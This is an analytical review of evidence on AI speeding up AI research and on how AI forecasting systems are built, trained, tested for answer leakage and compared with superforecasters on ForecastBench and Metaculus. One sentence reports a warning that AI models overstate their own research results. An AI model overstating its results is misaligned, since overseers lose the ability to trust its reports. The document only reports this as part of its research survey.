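Another estimate starts from what researchers produce. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues reject, assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helped only with coding. Under those assumptions, the speed-up is the square root of eight, or about 2.8. This estimate changes little if code and other work are easier or harder to substitute for each other.

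Kwa's central estimate is 2.5. It is adjusted for padding, because AI often writes more lines than a person would for the same purpose, and researchers may produce a lot of code of little value. With an exponent of 0.55 on labour, a speed-up of 2.8 would make research about 1.8 times as productive. If only algorithms benefit, overall progress would be 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast under Cotra's first step. This is below METR's central estimate but within the range that would not surprise METR.

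By the same formula, a tenfold speed-up from coding alone would require Anthropic's researchers to produce 100 times as much code as before, and the reported increase was eightfold. Kwa's figure is a few months older than Cotra's and code output was rising fast, but hardly fast enough to explain the gap. Either AI was also speeding up the rest of research a great deal by October, or tenfold is too high.

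### When the loop compounds

If better AI makes researchers faster, and faster researchers make better AI, progress could keep accelerating. Whether it does depends on a race between two effects. Suppose that each time algorithms become twice as efficient, AI multiplies research effort by f. Because ideas become harder to find, the next doubling takes d times as much effort as the last. Then:

Time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × d / f

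Here are three invented cases, in each of which the first doubling takes six months.

| Research effort grows by (f) | Effort needed grows by (d) | Successive doublings, in months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 6, 4.5, 3.4, 2.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 6, 6, 6, 6 |
| 1.41 | 1.5 | 6, 6.4, 6.8, 7.2 |

In the first case, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the total time would never exceed 24 months, however many doublings there were. This is hyperbolic growth, so some other limit would have to slow it before then. In the second case growth is exponential, and in the third growth gradually slows because of diminishing returns.

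The first and third cases could describe the same AI. AI labour doubles each time in both, but chips for experiments double along with it only in the first. In the third, the number of chips stays fixed, so under Cotra's formula research effort rises only by a factor of the square root of two. A shortage of chips can therefore stop the loop from compounding even if AI researchers are plentiful. They may well be, since Stewart reports an estimate that the chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million leading-model agents at once, though those chips couldn't run experiments at the same time.

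In practice the supply of chips is growing. Kwa calculates that if computing power triples every year and has an exponent of 0.45, that growth raises research input about 1.6-fold a year without any help from AI. So as long as companies keep adding chips, progress could stay exponential even if the loop can't sustain itself.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't tell what f and d are. A year is also too short to show whether diminishing returns will eventually offset the acceleration.

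### Can AI invent a training method?

AI help with code might speed up research for a while. But if researchers have to do the parts of their job in fixed proportions, they can become ten times as fast only if AI removes at least 90% of the time the job used to take. That would have to include much of the work of finding new ideas.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this ability. Epoch AI asked leading models to invent a technique that would improve training as much as one from a recent paper by human researchers, which the models had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The AI models ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and their best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Owen and Bye warn that AI will overstate its results.

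The test compared the models with a single human invention that was chosen because it worked, so many human researchers might also have failed. The models also had to work alone, whereas Anthropic's staff can supply the ideas and leave the engineering to AI. The result is therefore compatible with a large speed-up. It also agrees with METR's assessment, quoted in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's researchers told METR of "signs of life" suggesting that this could soon change. Until it does, human ideas will limit how far the loop can go.

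### Which way the causes point

Chips and algorithms support continued exponential growth. Chip sales are still doubling every nine months, and algorithms are improving quickly by any available measure. But neither is a reason to expect doubling times to keep shrinking. Chip sales are growing much more slowly than in 2023, and nobody has shown that human researchers alone are improving algorithms at an increasing pace.

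Automated research is the only cause that points to acceleration. METR's evidence makes it likely that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's work, but not that the effect is compounding. The main things that could slow growth are budgets that can't quadruple for many more years, training runs that outgrow the supply of chips, and the rising cost of reinforcement learning. These are more likely to matter in two or three years than in the next few months.

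Premise 1 is therefore well supported for the next year or two if "capability" means success at well-specified tasks. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled also covers only such tasks, and METR warned that the gains might not extend to messier work, where no program or language model can grade the answer.

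## How AI systems make forecasts

Premise 2 of the argument is that general progress in AI carries over to forecasting. How much it carries over depends on how AI systems forecast, because the language model is only one part of them. A scaffold, the software around the model, searches for news, asks the model the same question several times, combines the answers and corrects the result.

The developers of two such systems have published detailed tests of the parts. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Kevin Murphy, 2026) describes a system from the University of British Columbia, and *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes one from the investment firm Bridgewater.

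### One question, five runs

In January 2025 President Trump ordered that the Gulf of Mexico be renamed the Gulf of America. A forecasting tournament later asked whether the reference website WorldAtlas would display the new name before 1 July. Murphy's system answered this question in five separate runs, using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and searching only material from before the forecast date.

Each run has up to ten steps. At every step the model chooses an action, such as searching the web, opening a page or fetching a series of data. It also rewrites a short summary with its current probability, the evidence for and against, and the questions still open. Those open questions split the problem into parts and guide the next search. To keep the main model from drowning in text, the scaffold shows it brief extracts, and a cheaper model condenses the pages it chooses to read. One of the five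 runs went like this:

| Step | Probability | What the model found or concluded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Nothing yet |
| 1 | 5% | Attempts to rename places usually fail, with a base rate under 1% |
| 2 | 65% | Trump had signed an order, and Google Maps had changed its label |
| 3–9 | 65% | Mostly inconclusive searches, though the last showed that WorldAtlas uses fixed map images |
| 10 | 28% | Sites with fixed images take one to three years to update them |

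WorldAtlas did not show the new name in time. The base rate at step 1 suggested the correct outcome but was a poor fit, since most attempts to rename places don't have a presidential order behind them. The model lowered its forecast for the last time after combining details it had already found. The other four runs overlooked the point about fixed images and averaged 64%. The average of all five was 57%, which has a Brier score of 0.32, worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. Averaging the forecasts still helped slightly, since the runs' individual scores averaged about 0.36.

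In *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026), the forecasting company Mantic describes its more formal way of splitting questions. The model lists scenarios that could lead to the event and gives each a weight and a range of likely dates. Software then adds up the chance that the event happens before the deadline. To illustrate with invented numbers, WorldAtlas might have a 30% chance of deciding to relabel its maps promptly, and a 70% chance of finishing in time if it did. If it waited for a routine update instead, its chance of finishing in time might be only 10%. The total chance is then 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 28%.

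### Revising the estimate

Murphy tested the running summary by removing it. The results are given on ForecastBench's Brier Index, a 0-to-100 scale calculated as 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Keeping the summary raised the index by 3.0 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 with the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the index fell by 0.4, which could be chance. On questions from prediction markets, the summary also made forecasts from different Gemini runs much closer to one another, but it didn't do this for GPT-5.4. A scaffold can apparently make up for a weakness in one model that another model doesn't have.

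The model revises its probability informally at each step. The standard formal method is Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of an event by how many times likelier the new evidence would be if the event were going to happen than if it weren't. Murphy had a model rate, from 0 to 10, how typical each batch of search results would be if the event were going to happen and if it weren't, then calculated the probabilities from those ratings. On 80 questions, the best version of this method scored 65.7, compared with 70.4 for the informal revisions and 63.1 for the starting estimates alone. Because news articles repeat each other, a strict calculation counts the same evidence several times unless someone reduces its weight.

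Simple starting estimates account for much of the accuracy of AI forecasts. Murphy built a baseline without a language model, using market prices where they existed and historical base rates elsewhere. It scored 69.9 on 400 ForecastBench questions, compared with 73.3 for the full system. For questions about temperatures at French weather stations, the system bypasses the language model and counts how often the temperature exceeded the threshold around the same date in earlier years. Murphy found that the model struggled with the raw figures.

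### What each step adds

Alur and colleagues measured the parts of Bridgewater's system on 498 ForecastBench questions. The rows overlap, so the reductions can't be added together.

| Step | Brier score without it | With it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model directs its own searches | 0.1230 | 0.1140 | 7% |
| Average of ten runs instead of one run | 0.1182 | 0.1140 | 4% |
| Supervisor investigates disagreements between runs | 0.1140 | 0.1125 | 1% |
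| Formula pushes the average away from 50% | 0.1140 | 0.1076 | 6% |

Earlier studies found no benefit from search, possibly in part because of how the searches were done. When the model wrote three queries in advance and the scaffold supplied the results, using the weaker of two search services lowered the score only to 0.1217. The model did better when it could read one set of results before choosing the next query.

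Search mattered far more on 64 live questions in August 2025, where the system scored 0.10 with it and 0.36 without it. This is probably partly because the model's knowledge was more than a year out of date by then, but considerably more current relative to the ForecastBench questions.

The supervisor is the least convincing step. A supervisor model that only read the ten answers and wrote its own did worse than a plain average of them, because it gave outlying opinions too much weight. Bridgewater's version runs new searches to settle disagreements and replaces the average only when it is highly confident. Murphy tried a similar method on other ForecastBench questions and found it worse than averaging.

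Most of the gain from averaging comes from the first five runs. Combining different models can add more if they make different mistakes. Mantic found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made such similar forecasts that combining them helped little. It also found that Grok 4 was the hardest model to replace in Mantic's best combination.

### Averaging, then pushing

Suppose five runs give an event chances of 55%, 65%, 70%, 75% and 85%. Their average is 70%. Bridgewater's system then applies this formula to the average, p:

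Corrected probability = p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a), with a = √3, or about 1.73

This raises the odds to the power 1.73, so an average of 70% (odds of 2.33 to 1) would become 81% (4.34 to 1). An average of 30% would fall to 19%, and 50% would not change.

| Forecast | Brier score if the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The five runs, on average | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Their average, 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
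| After the push, 81% | 0.04 | 0.66 |

Averaging helps a little whatever the outcome, but pushing a forecast away from 50% helps only if events that the system puts at 70% happen more than about 76% of the time. Alur and colleagues found that language models are cautious in this way, often giving about 60% to events that should get 85%. They suspect that training on human feedback teaches models to hedge.

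The Good Judgment Project also moved its average forecasts closer to 0% or 100%, because its volunteers had different information. Runs of a single model share the same training, so for them this adjustment mostly corrects the model's tendency to stay too close to 50%. The adjustment also improved superforecasters' forecasts, and Alur and colleagues argue that a fair comparison should apply it to both the AI and the human forecasts.

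Pushing the average further from 50% makes a forecast worse when the average is already on the wrong side. In the WorldAtlas case, it would have turned 57% into 62% and raised the Brier score from 0.32 to 0.38. Some models also don't need the push. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, Murphy found no clear overall gain from fitting a correction of this kind to past results.

### Training on outcomes

Most forecasting systems use general-purpose models not trained specifically to forecast, but developers can use reinforcement learning to train a model for the task. They collect questions that resolved after the model's training data ends, so they know the answers but the model does not. The model makes several forecasts for each question, and each forecast receives a reward based on the actual outcome. Training then makes the model more likely to use the reasoning that led to the better-rewarded forecasts.

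Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this happen before that date?", with a reward based on the Brier score. Mantic used software from Thinking Machines, which published the work. The model's score on a set of tournament questions rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's, on a scale where always saying 50% gets 0 and perfect foresight gets 100. A version without Mantic's research and tools gained only 3 points and never reached the other version's starting score. Further training brought no more improvement.

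Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, needed more questions than people had written, so they used language models to generate more from news reports. About 248,000 articles yielded 745,000 draft questions, of which 52,000 remained after filtering. The filtering was important because some drafts gave away their answers. *Curating the Future*, a 2026 version of the study, reports that training on the raw questions made the models worse.

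The model had to name an answer, such as a country's next prime minister, and state a probability, q, that it was right. Part of the reward followed a version of the Brier score:

Reward = 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer, and −q² for a wrong one

A model can limit its penalty under this rule by assigning a probability near zero to its answers on hard questions, and Chandak and colleagues found that using the rule alone discouraged exploration. Rewarding only correct answers worsened calibration, so they combined the two. Their model, which has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), became competitive with much larger commercial models.

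*Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel and colleagues, 2025) brought a 14-billion-parameter model to at least the accuracy of OpenAI's o1. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2026) trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters that get current information from Wikipedia's past revisions or news summaries. These results show that small models had a lot to gain from practice, but not that the strongest models have as much to gain.

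### Why mathematics is easier to train

Forecasting gives slower and much weaker feedback than mathematics, where a program can check a proof in seconds. According to OpenForecaster, the website for Chandak and colleagues' project, forecasters must also seek out new information and weigh unreliable sources, which a fully specified maths problem doesn't require.

Practising on past events avoids the wait for answers, but it limits how far ahead a model can practise forecasting. If a model's training data end in January and its forecasting practice starts in December, it has eleven months of events to practise on. A model with more recent data has fewer, and most of the old questions are useless for it because its training data may already contain the answers.

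A single outcome is also poor evidence about a probability. If many events each have a 70% chance, forecasting 70% earns a better (lower) average Brier score than forecasting 90%, 0.21 against 0.25. But when an event happens, as it does seven times out of ten, the 90% forecast scores better, 0.01 against 0.09. Training therefore rewards overconfidence on most individual questions. It takes about 80 independent questions of this kind for the difference in average scores to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance. Distinguishing a 70% forecast from a 75% forecast by the same standard takes about 1,300 questions.

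Real forecasting questions aren't independent. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the 2024 US presidential election, which affected hundreds of political and economic questions about 2025. A forecaster who assumed one winner had about an even chance of appearing highly skilled on all of them. Ten thousand resolved questions may therefore provide far fewer than ten thousand independent pieces of evidence.

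Training can also teach a model what happened instead of how to forecast. If it learns who won an election and then practises on a question about the earlier primaries, the result gives it a strong hint. Putting the questions in date order removes that hint, but as Paleka and colleagues point out, the model then knows everything up to the previous question, so it only practises forecasting a short way ahead. Mantic's test has a related weakness, because its test questions came from spring 2025 but its training questions ran until December 2025. The model could have learned about some later events in training, so the gain from 38.6 to 45.8 may overstate how much the model's forecasting improved.

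### When a test contains the answer

Researchers often test forecasting systems on past questions too, because new ones can take months to resolve. The answer can leak into such a test in several ways. Suppose a researcher in 2025 used a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could only have been resolved in time for the test if the answer was "no". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set, and at least 10% in another, had resolved early in a way that gave the answer away.

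Search engines are another source of leaks. Websites update old pages without changing the date, and ranking systems reflect what later became important. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and allowed only results from before December 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently, although it became world-famous only with the Covid-19 pandemic. A model may also know about events after the official end date of its training data, since developers may add later material.

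A weak forecaster can get the best score in a test if its searches leak information from after the forecast date. When Alur and colleagues tried an open OpenAI model in their system, it scored better than any other model they tested. They then found that 17% of its news searches had leaked later information, affecting 57% of the questions. With their usual model, they estimated that only about 1.65% of search results contained leaks. Replacing that model's forecast with 50% on every question heavily flagged for leaks worsened its Brier score by less than 1%.

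Murphy's filters left suspected leaks in 1.5% of the search results that the model saw. These affected 14 of the 76 questions in the audit that used web search, and nobody knows how much they changed the forecasts. Paleka and colleagues argue that the risk of leaks makes published scores hard to trust, but they don't claim to have shown that leaks inflated those scores. Live questions avoid the problem, so they are better evidence for comparing AI with people.

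### What a stronger model supplies

General progress in AI has clearly helped forecasting. Mantic attributes the steady rise of AI scores in the Metaculus Cup, a major live tournament, mainly to more capable general-purpose models. But moving from one model to the next improves forecasts much less reliably. When Alur and colleagues changed the model inside their system, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.124 and the newer GPT-5 scored 0.141 (lower is better), about the same as a small open model. The system may suit o3, its default model, but GPT-5's longer time horizon on METR's tasks evidently didn't guarantee better forecasts.

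*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested newer models on 287 questions set on 1 July 2026. Without search, the best model scored only 55.0 on the Brier Index. Search improved all eight models that could use it, by 3.4 points on average. The gain correlated strongly with the number of pages a model read (0.83) but only weakly with its accuracy without search (0.24). Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate without search, but it read less than one page per question and gained only 2.4 points. Eight models are a small sample, and reading more may not have caused the larger gains. If it did, developers could get some of the improvement by getting models to read more, without making them more intelligent.

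Wang and colleagues also found recurring mistakes in the models' research. Some models relied on unofficial reports instead of newer official statements, or applied correct evidence to the wrong case. Stronger models should make fewer such mistakes and get better at choosing searches, finding suitable base rates and taking account of details such as WorldAtlas's fixed maps. Some of the scaffold may then become unnecessary, as the running summary apparently was for GPT-5.4.

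Even a stronger model is limited by the data its system can access and by how long outcomes take to arrive. Many ForecastBench questions depend on a database of armed conflicts whose data service requires special permission, so Murphy's system had to rely on web search for them. Developers can collect tens of thousands of resolved questions with lead times of weeks or months, but none about 2040. Chandak and colleagues found that training on short-range questions made a model's long-term predictions more consistent with one another, but nobody can yet check whether it made them more accurate.

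## How accurate AI forecasts are compared with the best humans

Answers can leak into tests on past events, so the best evidence about AI forecasters comes from live tests, in which nobody knows the outcome when the forecasters answer. Two large live tests include top human forecasters: the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench and Metaculus's FutureEval tournament series. By the summer of 2026, neither organisation could find a clear difference in accuracy between the best AI systems and the best people.

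### How ForecastBench compares people with AI

Every two weeks the institute publishes 500 yes-or-no questions about the future. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from public statistics and records. Bastani and colleagues give examples from September 2025, such as whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a world record a month later, and whether the Philippines would have more riots than usual. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. One was whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by the end of the month.

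In the original design of *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), each dataset question asks about up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead. Only the nearer dates have arrived, so the results mostly cover short lead times. For the first human results, superforecasters and members of the public answered 200 of the questions in July 2024. The superforecasters were clearly more accurate than the best AI model, and the best models did about as well as the public.

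The superforecasters haven't answered a new set since, while new models keep answering new questions. If the newer questions are easier, a plain Brier score will flatter the AI. The institute therefore adjusts for difficulty:

Adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question

The difficulty of a market question is the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from how well many forecasters did on them, adjusting for each forecaster's accuracy on other questions.

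Suppose a superforecaster scores 0.15 on hard market questions from 2024, where the market scored 0.17, and an AI scores 0.07 on easy ones from 2026, where the market scored 0.06. The superforecaster beat the market by 0.02 and the AI did worse than it by 0.01, so the superforecaster ranks higher despite the worse raw score. The institute then adds back the average difficulty of all the questions, so the published figures look like ordinary Brier scores.

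### From a clear gap to likely parity

In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (lower is better). These scores were 68% and 60% lower, respectively, than the score for always forecasting 50%. AI had already overtaken the public, whose median forecast had fallen from second to 22nd on the leaderboard within a year. The best models' scores were improving by about 0.016 a year. If that trend continued in a straight line, the best models would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

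The institute also let outside teams enter systems that used any tools they liked. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* in January 2026 that two of these entries shared second place. One was an early version of xAI's Grok 4.20, which averaged eight forecasts, and the other was a more elaborate system from the forecasting company Cassi. Both trailed the superforecasters by 0.017, and the projected date was still November.

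Some claims of parity in the spring were premature. In March, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that counts only dataset questions. By April, as more questions resolved, three of them had fallen back below the superforecasters, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. Good Judgment, which grew out of Tetlock's tournament team, sells superforecasters' forecasts.

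In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* made a stronger claim. Cassi's system had the best overall score of any AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the one observed would occur by chance about 41% of the time. For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was around 15%. Cassi's system was also the first AI to outrank the superforecasters on market questions, which the institute considers a better test of judgement because many concern one-off events.

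The institute said the results were more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead. But they don't establish parity, because only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August, too few to rule out a modest advantage for either side.

The published scores can also mislead anyone who compares them across dates. On a scale where higher is better, the superforecasters led the best AI by 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions in April. In August they trailed by 75.6 to 76.6, although they had made no new forecasts. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, traced their apparent decline to the step that adds back the average difficulty. The pool of market questions had become harder, which lowered everyone's published score. Dominus's formula makes it possible to put the April scores on August's scale:

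| Market questions | April, as published | April, on August's scale | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 80.3 | 75.6 | 75.6 |
| Best AI | 75.8 | about 72 | 76.6 |
| Market price on the due date | 76.3 | 72.3 | 72.3 |

AI overtook the market because the top AI score rose by nearly five points, from slightly below the market's score to well above it. That rise was faster than the earlier trend, but it depends on a single system whose score may have been due to luck.

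### A straight line instead of an exponential

Forecasting accuracy has improved at a fairly steady rate, while the length of software tasks that AI can complete has grown exponentially. On ForecastBench, GPT-4, released in March 2023, had an adjusted Brier score (an error measure) of 0.131. GPT-4.5, released 23 months later, scored 0.101, which is 23% lower. Over the same period, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow about fortyfold on METR's trend since 2023.

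Time horizons on software tasks increased fortyfold while forecasting error fell by about a quarter. The two trends use different units, so this doesn't mean that forecasting has fallen behind other abilities. But the size of the error matters more than the length of the software tasks for judging whether forecasts will become more reliable.

The straight line was nonetheless a good guide in the short run. It pointed to parity in November 2026, and the institute announced likely parity four months before that, well within the projected interval. But a gain of 0.016 a year from 0.081 would lead to perfect foresight in about five years, so the improvement has to slow down before then.

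### Metaculus's Pros against the best bots

Metaculus has an advantage over ForecastBench because its human and AI forecasters answer the same questions at about the same time. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes its tournament from January to April 2026, in which automated forecasters (bots) answered 297 scored questions, including some with numerical or multiple-choice answers. Ten Pro forecasters, whom Metaculus picks for their records on the site, answered 99 of those questions. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes of that period and couldn't see the Pros' forecasts.

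Metaculus combines the ten Pros into one team and the ten best bots into another. It picks the bots by their results on questions the Pros didn't answer, so a lucky run on the shared questions can't earn a bot its place. The score for each question compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

Bot team's score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

If an event happens after the bots gave it 60% and the Pros gave it 66%, the bots score about −9.5. A score of zero is a tie. An average score can be turned back into a ratio of probabilities, as in the last column here:

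| Season | Bot team's average score | Pros clearly ahead? | Extra probability the Pros typically gave to the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes | 12% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No | 9% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes | 19% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes | 22% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No | 1.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No | 0.3% |

The extra probability is relative, so 22% more means 61% instead of 50%. Wilson reports that if the teams had been equally good in the summer, chance would have produced at least as large a gap about 94% of the time. The spring result was nearly as close, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. That range corresponds to the Pros typically giving the outcome anywhere from 5% more probability than the bots did to 2% less.

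The bots showed no clear improvement over the first four seasons, then nearly caught up in the fifth. Those early scores were imprecise, and Metaculus thinks the bots' true level could have been about −15 throughout. The results are therefore a poor basis for estimating yearly progress, but they show that the gap was much smaller in 2026 than in mid-2025.

Only a carefully chosen team of bots matched the Pro team. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros. In the spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51, while teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. Averaging the best bots appears to improve their forecasts, but adding weaker ones eventually makes the team worse. The best individual people still ranked above the best individual bots. Pros took the top four places in the summer and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring.

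How bots compare with the Pros may also depend on the type of question. In the spring, the bot team did worse than the Pros on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions but better on numerical ones. Metaculus warns against relying on these differences, since only nine of the shared questions were multiple-choice.

### How much the scaffold is worth

Metaculus also enters simple bots that give different models the same short prompt and a summary of the news. One that used OpenAI's o1 won the bot tournament in early 2025, and one that used o3 came second that spring. The best of these bots came only 14th in autumn 2025 and 18th in spring 2026, as other developers built better scaffolds.

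*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of 11 Metaculus analyses, estimates that a good scaffold was worth nine months of progress in the models themselves. In autumn 2025, the top five bots with scaffolds beat a simple bot by 5 to 11 points per question. New models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so the scaffolds' advantage was equivalent to between about six months and a year of model progress.

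This helps explain why predictions of parity have differed. The best model with a simple prompt was about 16 points behind the Pros, and a straight-line projection had it matching them around June 2027. In July 2026 Astral Codex Ten added nine months of progress for the scaffold and estimated that the best systems were at about 31 points and the Pros at 36, a gap of roughly six months. The tournament results suggest an even smaller gap. Several people in the field had told Alexander that the nine-month figure, which was already old, underestimated the scaffold's value.

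### The Metaculus Cups

Bots also enter the Metaculus Cup, an open contest with about fifty questions each season. In the Spring 2026 Cup, people took the top two places and a bot from Preseen came third. de Neufville reports that on 20 August, with the Summer Cup still running, a bot called laertes was first with 661 points, the human forecaster benshindel was second with 621, and bots held five of the top ten places. In July, Metaculus users had put the chance of a bot winning that Cup at 15%. The Fall Cup runs until 1 January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026).

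De Neufville compares the Cups to exhibition matches, and the turnover in the top ten supports that comparison. When Alexander checked the summer standings, only two people and two bots from the spring top ten were still in the top ten, and another Preseen bot had dropped to 40th.

Rankings in an open contest also depend on who takes part. A simple Metaculus bot came 33rd of 1,130 in the Spring Cup, in the top 3%, but most entrants answer few questions. Among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, it was still 33rd, below the middle.

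### Is the human baseline out of date?

Good Judgment's main complaint about ForecastBench is that the superforecasters stopped competing in 2024. *Not So Fast*, which the company published a week after the institute's announcement, argues that a snapshot of people working largely alone doesn't represent superforecasting. The superforecasters had to answer many questions quickly and didn't revise their forecasts as news came in. About eight answered each question, while the company's smallest commissions use at least 16. Tetlock's tournament had shown that teamwork improves accuracy, so a properly organised group might well have done better.

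The institute accepts that its comparison becomes less reliable with time, but the adjustment for difficulty seems to work fairly well. In the institute's simulations, rankings based on adjusted scores had a correlation of 0.91 with forecasters' true ranking, compared with 0.64 for rankings based on plain Brier scores. Dominus also checked whether the superforecasters had received an unusually favourable mix of market questions. Correcting for the mix improved their score by only 0.0006.

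On the other hand, a reader of the October report by Bastani and colleagues pointed out that it compared a single model's forecast with the median of a group of superforecasters, and a group's median is usually more accurate than its individual members. That objection was stronger in 2025 than it is now, because the leading AI systems also average several forecasts.

Much of Good Judgment's complaint doesn't apply to the Metaculus tournaments, because the Pros are a current team who discuss the questions. In July Good Judgment cited Metaculus's statement that its Pros had beaten the bots "by a large margin" every time. That was true of most of the results up to mid-2025. Metaculus later published its spring and summer 2026 results, which were close to a tie.

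The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, along with new dataset questions and questions that ask for a range of values. The human benchmark is changing, because people now use AI as well. The Metaculus review cites an experiment with 991 participants in which access to an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo made people's forecasts 24–28% more accurate. A superforecaster in 2026 may therefore be more accurate than the same person was in 2024, partly because of AI.

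### Do the questions favour looking things up?

An AI can quickly check hundreds of statistics, which helps with the dataset questions. The templates for these questions have also been public for years, so developers can prepare for them. Good Judgment adds that many market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are similar to the dataset questions. Few people would hire superforecasters to predict a city's temperature next month, and the company's clients tend to ask about new political situations with little data.

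The institute agrees that AI may have an advantage on dataset questions, but it also publishes separate scores for market questions, and Cassi's system led on those too. Dataset questions therefore can't fully explain its lead. The bots also nearly tied on Metaculus, which writes many of its own questions and covers politics, law and health as well as economics.

Looking things up is less clearly an unfair advantage. De Neufville now thinks people often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take them too long. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one Cup question and followed Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans for another. If such research produces a better forecast, the gain in accuracy is real. The objection matters most for questions where nobody has collected the relevant data, and neither test has enough of those to show whether AI or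 people forecast them better.

### With hundreds of entries, somebody gets lucky

Dominus examined the 527 ForecastBench entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions. If all 527 were exactly as accurate as the market, about 13 would still seem significantly better than it by the usual statistical test. With so many entries, the top one probably owes some of its score to luck.

After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus found that 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. Without the correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters stood out, beating the market by 0.0220 and 0.0173 on the adjusted Brier score.

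Dominus argues that these two should be tested without a correction because other people had named them before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the standard of comparison from the start, but much less convincing for Cassi. The institute named Cassi's system in July because it topped the leaderboard, and the August analysis used many of the same questions. The same luck could have put the system at the top and made it look good in Dominus's test.

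A test on new questions would settle this, and the Metaculus tournaments come close to that. Cassi's bot came sixth among the bots in the spring, and on 20 August it was fourth overall in the Summer Cup. A system that does well in several separate contests is unlikely to be just lucky, even if its exact rank is partly due to chance.

### Copying the market

On ForecastBench's main leaderboard, forecasters can see a recent market price for each market question, and copying it earns a good score even if they know nothing about the events. Suppose there are ten questions, and the market price is 90% for five events and 10% for the other five. The likelier outcome happens on nine of them. Those nine forecasts each have a squared error of 0.01 and the other has 0.81, so the market's Brier score, which is the average, is 0.09. Someone who copies every price gets the same score, which is 70 on the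 institute's 100-point scale.

The copier scores zero on the adjusted scale because the scale uses the market's own score to measure difficulty. Another forecaster might agree with nine of the prices but see a reason to doubt the tenth, and give that event 60% instead of 90%. The error on that question would fall from 0.81 to 0.36, giving the forecaster a Brier score of 0.045, compared with the copier's 0.09. That improvement comes from information that wasn't in the price.

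GPT-4.5, the best model in October 2025, certainly copied market prices. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen, and on 26 of 122 questions it gave the exact price. Its narrow gap to the superforecasters therefore overstated how well it could forecast alone. Dominus also compared runs of the institute's own models with and without the price. The models scored 51.5 without it, barely better than always saying 50%, and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9, so the models' changes to it made their forecasts worse.

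*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a June preprint from Vaticinus Research, reaches a similar conclusion about leading models over 25 rounds of ForecastBench. More capable models added no more information to the market price than less capable ones, but the superforecasters did add information.

The superforecasters had seen the market prices too. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Good forecasters should take market prices into account, but they should be judged on whether their forecasts are more accurate than the market's.

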